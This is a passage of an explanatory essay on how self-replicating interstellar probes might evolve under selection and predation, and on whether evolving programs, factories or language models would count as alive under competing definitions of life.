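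Bacteria also pose a problem for Kowald's conclusion. They have imperfect components, finite resources and finite lifespans, yet their lineages have lasted for billions of years because the cells that fail leave no descendants. Probes could be more vulnerable than bacteria, since a lone probe at a distant star might have no healthier neighbour to replace it. Even so, badly designed probes could suffer an error catastrophe, but it seems that better design could prevent one.

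### Thirty-seven doublings

If some errors do get through, natural selection needs time to act on them. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, but placing a probe at each would take only about 37 doublings, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion.

In the example of the million machines, a variant with a 5% advantage needed 283 generations to reach half the population. Over the 37 generations needed to fill the galaxy, the ratio of variants to ordinary probes would grow by a factor of only 1.05³⁷, or about six. A variant that began as one probe in a million would end up as about six in a million.

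Luck would matter more than such a small advantage. Even a useless mutation, if it appeared in one of the 1,024 probes that existed after ten doublings, would end up in about 134 million probes. A 5% advantage would raise that to about 500 million, still less than 0.4% of the total.

However, 37 generations is a minimum, because it assumes that every probe can find an empty star. NASA's group pointed out that travel speed soon limits expansion. The number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the elapsed time, while unrestricted doubling is exponential. The group assumed that probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light and can use one star in ten. If such probes doubled every 500 years, then at the density of stars near the Sun they would outgrow the supply of empty stars after about 21 doublings, when there were around two million probes.

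After that, only probes near the edge can still reach empty stars. If each hop covers 10 light years, a lineage needs 5,000 generations to advance 50,000 light years, which is plenty for a 5% advantage to matter. With hops of 1,000 light years, it needs only 50 generations. Designers who were worried about evolution could therefore choose long hops.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took this approach much further in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their plan, a civilisation dismantles a planet such as Mercury to surround its star with solar collectors, then uses the energy to launch probes directly at millions or even billions of other galaxies. The six hours in the title are how long the Sun would take to put out the energy needed for the launches. A probe would start making copies only after it arrived, so very few generations would separate the original design from its descendants.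 If there were three, a 5% advantage per generation would raise a variant's odds by only 16%. The machines that built the collectors would have to multiply many more times, but close to home, where people could inspect them.

Selection can act for far longer after expansion ends. If probes wear out after 10,000 years and build their own replacements, 283 generations take 2.8 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so a population that filled it early could have gone through hundreds of thousands of generations.

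### Speed at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that selection would eventually leave the frontier of an expanding civilisation to the colonists who spread fastest, even if they wasted resources to do it. This would happen whatever the first colonists wanted. The paper assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists inherit the behaviour of those who sent them, and that nobody can control the frontier from behind.

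Selection can work much faster at the frontier of an expanding population of probes than in a well-mixed population. Suppose ordinary probes spend 500 years building copies at each star and 100 years flying to the next, or 600 years per hop. A hastier type spends 30 fewer years building, so each hop takes 570 years. After 20 hops it is a full hop ahead, because 20 × 570 and 19 × 600 are both 11,400 years. From then on, the hastier type reaches empty stars first in that direction.

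Wasting 90% of the material at every star would not affect the hasty type at the frontier, because its descendants would already have moved on. Probes that arrived later would have less to use. A slower type that used the material more carefully might support far more probes in the long run, but it would find the stars ahead already occupied and stripped.

Hanson's conclusion depends on inherited differences between probes. If error-correcting codes kept every probe identical, selection would have no hasty type to favour. But if several groups launched probes of different designs, the fastest design would take most of the frontier even without copying errors. A civilisation that wanted careful expansion would have to be alone, or agree with its rivals before anyone launched.

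### Probes that prey on probes

Behind the frontier, another probe might be the richest source of refined materials. Forgan examines Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand's suggestion that some probes would mutate into predators and take others apart to build copies of themselves. If the predators nearly wiped out their prey, this might explain why nobody has seen a probe.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how such predators could arise. After a large enough copying error, a probe might no longer recognise the original type as its own kind and would treat it as raw material. NASA's group had proposed building predators on purpose to control small machines that had become too numerous.

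Forgan modelled 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the galaxy, each with its own populations of prey and predators, and let some probes migrate between neighbouring stars. Apart from migration, the number of prey *R* and of predators *P* at one star change at the rates

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the largest number the star can support. Predators eat prey at a rate set by *a*, multiply at a rate that depends on *c* and on how many prey they find, and die at rate *m*. The two populations first rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years. In the simplest version of the model, they then settle at steady levels, with the prey population at *m*/*c*.

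With Forgan's numbers, each star could support 20,000 prey, but predation leaves about 1,000 prey and roughly 430 predators. That is still plenty of probes at every star. Large populations of prey also survived when he varied their growth rate, the number each star could support and the rate of migration. He concluded that predators do not solve the Fermi paradox.

The number of surviving prey depends heavily on the predators' efficiency. Since prey settle at *m*/*c*, predators that multiplied a thousand times as well on the same food would leave about one prey probe per star, few enough for chance to eliminate them easily. Forgan's prey double about every 350,000 years at best, compared with one year for NASA's factory. Faster-reproducing prey would not raise the number of survivors in this model, because the extra prey would only feed more predators. The model also starts with both types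 present and keeps their abilities fixed, so prey cannot evolve defences as Tierra's hosts did.

The 2022 paper finds shortcomings in Forgan's assumptions but agrees with his conclusion. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The first probes, which are the prey, spread outwards in all directions at top speed, and a predator that appears later has to stop and reproduce as often as they do. Predators that stopped less often might catch up in one direction, but not in all directions at once. In an unlimited space, the region with predators would therefore always be smaller than the region with prey. The galaxy is finite, so predators could catch up after the prey had reached its edge, but by then the prey would have visited every star.

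The answers to the five questions are less certain here than for software, because most of these machines exist only as designs:

| Question | Lunar factory (proposed) | Evolving robots (experiments) | Interstellar probes (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it copy? | Its machinery and program, apart from imported parts | Nothing by itself, since outside equipment builds offspring from a digital genome | The whole probe and its description |
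| Where does variation come from? | Redesign by people, and perhaps by the factory's own computer | Random changes to genomes and mixing of two parents | Copying errors, redesign, or rival launches |
| What is scarce? | Parts from Earth | Ready-made components and assembly time | Empty stars at first, then materials and energy |
| What decides which copies persist? | People, as long as their controls work | Researchers' tests | Speed at the frontier, and later competition and perhaps predators |
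| Does adaptation accumulate? | Unknown | Little evidence so far | Hardly at all with good error correction, possibly for billions of years without it |

The designers of the first probe could settle much of this before launch. Perfect copies would be safer, but a fixed design might fail at stars whose asteroids lacked an element it needed. Probes that could redesign themselves would work at more kinds of star and so leave more descendants, which would give a designer who wanted to reach every star a reason to allow redesign. Any mistake in the limits on redesign would then spread with the probes. At a tenth of the speed of light, the first ones would soon be too far away to correct quickly. A radio message takes 1,000 years to reach a probe 1,000 light years away, long enough for two more generations at 500 years each.

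## Whether evolving machines would count as alive

Even if self-replicating probes spread through the galaxy and evolved for billions of years, biologists might not agree that they were alive. The Darwinian definition of life excludes them only because it contains the word "chemical", but it is one of many definitions. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135, the oldest from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* suggests that there may be thousands.

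### Five kinds of definition

Hintze, who bred self-replicating language models, sorts the main definitions into five families:

| Definition | What something needs to be alive | What the definition explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic (Erwin Schrödinger, 1944) | It keeps itself in order by using energy from its surroundings | Why organisms don't quickly decay | Fire uses energy too |
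| Chemoton (Tibor Gánti, 1971) | It combines a metabolism, a membrane and a template that carries information | What the simplest cell would need | Viruses evolve but have no metabolism of their own |
| Autopoietic, or "self-making" (Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, 1980) | It is a network that produces its own components and its own boundary | How an individual keeps itself in existence | Parasites get some of what they need from their hosts |
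| Darwinian (Gerald Joyce, 1994) | It is a self-sustaining chemical system that can evolve by natural selection | How living things adapt | Mules are sterile |
| Cluster | It has enough of a family of typical properties | Why there are borderline cases | Nobody has settled how many properties are enough |

The physicist Schrödinger tried to reconcile organisms with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to increase. He argued that organisms maintain their own order by creating disorder around them. Gánti, Maturana and Varela were more interested in how a single cell works. In an autopoietic cell, chemical reactions make both the molecules that carry out those reactions and the membrane that holds them together. Maturana and Varela thought this kind of life could exist without evolution.

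The Darwinian definition had a more practical purpose. According to Walker in *Life doesn't have to be biological*, a working group in NASA's exobiology programme developed the wording, and researchers use it as a guide in the search for life beyond Earth. A guide can still be useful if it has some exceptions. This one leaves out mules and may include prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold and can evolve as they spread.

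Cluster accounts define life by a set of properties instead of a single test. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, lists nine that people usually mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. A mule has all of these except reproduction, so it easily counts as alive. But a cluster account also needs a way to decide which properties matter most, because a different weighting can change whether a virus or a program counts as alive.

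### Why mules are a problem for the Darwinian definition

Only populations evolve, since an individual animal keeps the same genes all its life. On a strict reading of the Darwinian definition, a lion population is therefore alive and each lion is only part of it. Boden objects that this reverses what people normally mean, since lions and oak trees are the standard examples of living things. Mules are an even harder case for the definition, because they eat, grow and heal like other animals but, unlike lions, can almost never contribute offspring to an evolving population.

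One way to repair the Darwinian definition is to count an individual as alive if it belongs to a self-reproducing species that has evolved. Boden replies that this still leaves it unclear whether mules are alive, and that whether an animal is alive shouldn't depend on facts outside the animal. She also imagines genetic engineers creating an organism that copies itself faithfully and cannot vary. It could feed, grow and reproduce, but the definition would exclude it.

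A population that had stopped evolving would be at best "dormant", in Boden's word. Under the Darwinian definition, Hintze's frozen populations, for example, stopped being alive when they lost the ability to mutate, although their organisms kept copying themselves.

The biologist Eörs Szathmáry avoids the difficulty by using two categories, living systems and units of evolution. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) includes his definition among those it collected from 68 researchers. A living system has a metabolism, a boundary and a control system that work together, as in Gánti's chemoton. A unit of evolution belongs to a population that can evolve. Most organisms are both, but a mule is only a living system, and a virus would be only a unit of evolution because it has no metabolism of its own.

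### Where the verdicts on machines diverge

The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that definitions based on familiar biochemistry risk "Earth chauvinism", and Hintze drops the word "chemical" from the Darwinian definition for a similar reason. Without it, the five definitions apply to four kinds of machine roughly as follows:

| Definition | Tierra program | Exactly copied weight file | Language model that trains its offspring | Self-replicating factory (proposed) |
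|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Only through the computer that runs it | Only through the computer that runs it | Arguably, since training turns electricity into order | Yes |
| Chemoton | No, it has only the template | No, it has only information | No, it has only the template | Partly, with a template and a kind of metabolism but no membrane |
| Autopoietic | No, the simulator sets its boundary and supplies its processor | No | Barely, since it builds a successor but does not maintain itself | Nearly, if it makes and repairs all its own parts |
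| Darwinian | Yes | No, unless different models compete | Yes | Only if copies inherit differences |
| Cluster | Borderline | Mostly no | Borderline | Mostly yes |

Hintze thinks language models come close to being autopoietic, because they already write code and training data for other language models, and each one is enclosed in a file. But an autopoietic system keeps producing itself, while a model that trains a successor reproduces without changing its own weights. Hintze also argues that language models are not so different from organisms in thermodynamic terms. That is true, but a spreadsheet also needs electricity and puts data in order, so the similarity doesn't help much in deciding what is alive.

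Whether the weight file counts as alive depends on what else is in the population. The file belongs to an evolving population while several different models are copying themselves, but not after its own type has displaced the others.

Szathmáry's two categories show why the definitions disagree:

| | Can evolve as part of a population | Cannot evolve |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds and maintains itself** | Bacterium, factory whose copies inherit changes | Mule, factory whose description never changes |
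| **Relies on something else to build or run it** | Virus, Tierra program, language model that trains its offspring | Identical copies of a weight file |

Under the Darwinian definition, everything in the left-hand column of the table is alive. Under the autopoietic definition, everything in the top row is, provided the factory makes all its own parts. A Tierra program of 80 instructions therefore meets the Darwinian definition but not the autopoietic one. The reverse is true of a factory that uses error-correcting codes to keep its description fixed, even if it covers the Moon with working copies of itself. Identical copies of a weight file meet neither definition, even if the model in the file is more capable than anything else in the table.

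### Is a simulated organism alive?

Many people would reject the verdict on Tierra because they think its programs only simulate life. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee is a well-known critic of the idea that simulated life could be actual life. The general objection is that a representation is different from what it represents. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated organism wouldn't be alive.

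Researchers distinguish weak artificial life, which uses computer models to study life, from strong artificial life, which holds that some programs would literally be alive. Almost nobody objects to the weak version. Christopher Langton, who designed the self-copying loops, defended the strong version by arguing that life is "a property of the organization of matter" and does not depend on which matter is organised. Thomas Ray agreed. He described his later project, a network of computers where programs could move in search of unused memory, as an experiment in creating new forms of life.

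The storm comparison works better against some artificial organisms than others. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, an agent's "food" is a number that represents food, so nothing is actually eaten. A Tierra program, however, actually copies itself rather than representing a creature that does. The computer writes a second copy of the program's instructions into memory, taking up space that other programs could have used. Copying, competition and selection are therefore real in Tierra, and only the processor that runs the programs is simulated.

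This reply should persuade someone who thinks life consists of evolution, but it won't persuade someone who thinks life is essentially chemical, because the copying can be real without being chemical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises chemical objections for ruling out strong artificial life "by fiat". But Langton also assumes part of what he needs to prove when he says that the organisation is what matters.

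### Does life need a metabolism?

Boden's objection is more specific. She accepts that most properties on her list could belong to a program, but metabolism ties life to the physical world. How much it excludes depends on what the word means, and she distinguishes three meanings:

| Meaning of metabolism | Tierra program | Robot that recharges its own battery | Self-replicating factory |
|---|---|---|---|
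| Depending on energy to exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having an individual store of energy and spending it on activities | No | Yes | Yes, if it stores solar power |
| Using energy to build and maintain one's own body | No | No | Disputable |

Langton and Ray point out that virtual creatures need energy too, because they vanish if someone unplugs the computer. Boden agrees that this makes them alive in the weakest sense. But a volcano also depends on energy, and nobody would say it metabolises.

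A robot can come closer than most virtual creatures to using energy as a living thing does. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and interrupted what they were doing to recharge their batteries. They had their own limited supply of energy and used it up by acting. Most virtual creatures have only a number labelled "energy", and the computer running them draws its electricity from the mains.

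Computing time is a harder case than Boden's examples. In Jha and colleagues' soups of random code, a program with more units of energy executed more instructions than its partner. An AI agent that rents a server stops running when its money is gone. Both use up a limited resource as they act, much as the tortoises did, although neither stores any energy itself.

Biologists usually define metabolism more strictly, as an organism taking in matter and energy, using them to build and repair its own body, and storing some of the energy for when no more is available. Boden concludes that this excludes virtual creatures and robots as people imagined them at the time. The conclusion seems right for software. A program does not wear out and rebuild itself from new material as it runs, and people do most of the work of maintaining its computer.

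Boden argues that life, when defined by metabolism, needs biochemistry because an organism has to make the molecules its body consists of. This argument seems weaker when applied to self-replicating factories. NASA's proposed factory would make its own materials and parts from lunar soil. If it also repaired itself and stored solar energy, it would do most of what Boden requires of a metabolism, though by different chemical means. Saying that it isn't alive would then require a separate reason for thinking that the chemistry has to be like ours.

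### Viruses and borrowed machinery

Software also depends on computers it doesn't make, so it may not be "self-sustaining" as the Darwinian definition requires. Hintze replies that no organism is self-sustaining in so strict a sense. People need other species to supply the amino acids their bodies can't make, and they need a partner to reproduce. A virus takes far more from its host, including the machinery that copies it. He argues that if viruses are alive, dependence on a computer can't disqualify a language model.

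The argument's weak point is its assumption that viruses are alive. Hintze calls them clearly alive, but only some biologists agree. Others think they aren't alive, and a third group thinks a virus is alive only inside an infected cell and is more like a seed outside it. The comparison therefore shows that a replicator can evolve using borrowed machinery, but a sceptic can accept this and still deny that either viruses or programs are alive.

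In *Varieties of living things*, Dupré and O'Malley (2009) treat dependence as a normal part of life. They argue that life arises when entities that form lineages collaborate in metabolism. On this view, a virus could take part in life through the cell it infects, but it is less clear what a program could collaborate with. A computer uses energy but doesn't metabolise in the biologist's sense. The people who build and repair computers do metabolise, but they are much less closely connected to a program than a cell is to a virus inside it.

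Machines may also differ from organisms in what their activity is for. The philosopher Nicholson argues that an organism's activities maintain its own organisation, while a machine serves purposes outside itself. This fits a language model that answers customers' questions, since answering them helps keep the model in existence only if its owner approves. It fits Tierra's parasites badly, because their instructions only got them copied, and Ray had not designed them to do that, although he had a purpose for the whole experiment.

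### Intelligence and the off switch

People are more likely to wonder whether a chatbot is alive than whether a Tierra program is, because the chatbot talks. De Collibus, in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, calls this a mistake. A mosquito is alive but not very intelligent. Living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, and nobody has shown that intelligence can give rise to life.

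De Collibus seems right that intelligence is no evidence of life. None of the first four definitions includes it, and the exactly copied weight file fits them worst, however well the model reasons. Boden's list includes adaptation and responsiveness, which are closer to intelligence, but a bacterium has both.

His other arguments are weaker. He points out that people can switch a language model off and restart it without it ever being alive or dead. But a frozen spore may also be inactive for years. Boden says that even if its metabolism stopped completely in that time, we wouldn't call it dead as long as it could start again. Being able to stop and restart therefore doesn't rule out life.

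De Collibus also thinks it makes no sense to ask whether AI is alive until artificial life is about as complex as biological life. One project, for example, is still struggling to simulate a nematode worm. Hintze answers that complexity isn't required. Viruses evolve, and they are far simpler than a worm. Researchers can now test whether a machine's offspring can reproduce and inherit variation.

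### Could any definition settle the question?

Perhaps scientists know too little about life to define it. Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba made this argument in 2002 by comparing life with water. Alchemists used the word "water" for several liquids, including *aqua fortis* ("strong water"), which is nitric acid. They needed a theory of molecules, rather than a more careful definition, to tell which liquids belonged together. That theory showed that water is H₂O. Cleland thinks biology still lacks an equivalent theory of life, and that adopting a definition too early could lead researchers to overlook unfamiliar forms of life. She prefers tentative criteria that researchers can revise.

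A theory of life would be easier to develop with more than one kind of life to study. All known organisms share a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example, which *Life's mechanism* (2020) points out may not be typical. Evolving machines are an imperfect second example because people design them. Self-copying programs that arise from random code are more independent because nobody writes them, but people still choose the programming language and the rules of the simulation.

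In 2012, the philosopher Edouard Machery doubted that a definition of life would be worth having, even with better evidence. The everyday idea of life need not match any scientific category, and even a word as simple as "dog" has exceptions and unclear cases. *Life's mechanism* replies that a long-winded definition of "dog" can still separate dogs from grey wolves with high confidence. However, people already agree on nearly all the animals that a definition of "dog" should cover. They don't agree on whether viruses or digital organisms are alive, so they can't use these cases to test a definition of life.

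Dupré (2025), in *The meaning of 'life'*, gives another reason why a strict definition is unlikely. He thinks life consists more of intertwined processes than of separate things. Organisms pass through very different stages, and most depend on partnerships with other species, so a definition may have no clean boundary to describe.

Scientists could also settle the matter by choosing a definition. After decades of debate about when a person has died, physicians adopted whole-brain death as their criterion. They did so because they judged that irreversibility was what mattered for their purposes, not because a discovery forced them to. Biologists could likewise decide to speak of "evolutionary life" and "metabolic life", and Tierra's programs would then be an example of only the first.

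### What 68 researchers answered

Bender and colleagues tried to map the disagreement by asking researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences, without restricting themselves to life on Earth. Forty-one of the respondents worked in the United States and the rest in 13 other countries. Two also co-wrote the study. *Biological Theory* later published the analysis, and the unabridged replies appear in *What is Life?* (2026), a special issue of a journal.

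Three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, then compared every possible pair of definitions. They scored each pair from −1 for opposed to 1 for fully aligned. Each model scored a pair three times in each order, which makes 18 scores for each of the 2,278 pairs, or about 41,000 in all. The researchers averaged these and converted each average score *r* into a distance:

d = √(2(1 − r))

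The distance between two definitions is 0 if they agree completely, about 1.4 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposed. A clustering program started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the closest groups, producing eight clusters.

The two largest clusters contain 45 of the 68 definitions, or 66%. One, with 24 definitions, describes life as a goal-directed system that processes information to keep itself going. The other, with 21, describes it as a self-organising process that uses energy to stay far from equilibrium. Two small clusters, with 11 definitions between them, focus on replication. Four definitions reject the search for a universal definition, and two treat the boundary between living and non-living as a product of how observers see the world. The researchers judged that 54% of the definitions make life a matter of degree.

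The Darwinian definition looks less central here than it does in research on artificial life. Bender and colleagues sorted the definitions by hand and listed only 14 under replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity. That count is too low, because it leaves out at least two people, Audrey Dussutour and George Ellis, who explicitly require reproduction. Still, most respondents emphasised how a system keeps itself going, and by that standard the factory has a stronger claim to being alive than the Tierra program.

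Whether a machine counts as alive can depend on small differences in how a definition is worded. Chris Adami, one of the researchers behind Avida, wrote that life is "information that can replicate itself", and an AI agent that copies its own weights might meet that definition. Andy Adamatzky's complete answer was "Reproduction. with mutations", which would exclude the same agent if its copies were exact. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of both this survey and the experiments with random code, explicitly allowed for life on a computer, while another respondent said life requires carbon.

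The survey can't show what scientists in general believe, since the researchers chose the respondents and say that the sample isn't representative. The division into eight clusters is also uncertain. The models' scores agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.81, but the models divided the definitions into anywhere from 7 to 11 clusters. Only 54% of pairs of definitions were consistently grouped together or consistently kept apart. The models may share biases because they learned from much of the same text.

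Bender and colleagues suggest that today's language models might belong between two clusters of definitions of life, one about goal-directed systems and the other about self-replicating information. But they only compared the definitions with one another and did not test any machine against them.

### Alive does not mean sentient

Calling a machine alive would not show that it can feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates life from sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and from moral considerability, which means that something's interests count morally for its own sake. People kill bacteria whenever they clean a kitchen, and few think this wrongs the bacteria. Even if the programs that Tierra's reaper constantly deleted were alive by the Darwinian definition, it wouldn't follow that deleting them was wrong.

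Some people think that living things without minds also deserve moral consideration. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* suggests that AI might become complex enough to count as alive without being a conscious person, and asks whether people could then treat it rightly or wrongly, as they arguably can a forest or an ant colony. To apply this view to a machine, someone would have to explain what makes harming a forest wrong and show that the machine has the same feature. If the harm is wrong because the forest is beautiful or because other species live there, that reason wouldn't carry over to a self-copying program.

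Whether evolving machines count as alive would matter more if only living things could be sentient. The encyclopedia mentions this as a possible starting point, with life necessary for sentience and sentience necessary for moral consideration, so a machine that wasn't alive would be owed none. But we would still have to decide what kind of life sentience requires. If it requires a body that maintains itself, evolving programs would lack sentience however long they had evolved, whereas a language model might be sentient without reproducing if the right kind of information processing is enough.

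*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* notes that there is no consensus on the minimum that consciousness requires, so whether an AI system could be conscious has no definitive answer. A language model could therefore be sentient even though its weight file fails the Darwinian and autopoietic tests for life. To learn whether switching the model off would harm it, researchers would have to study what happens inside it while it runs. Knowing whether it can copy itself would be of little help.
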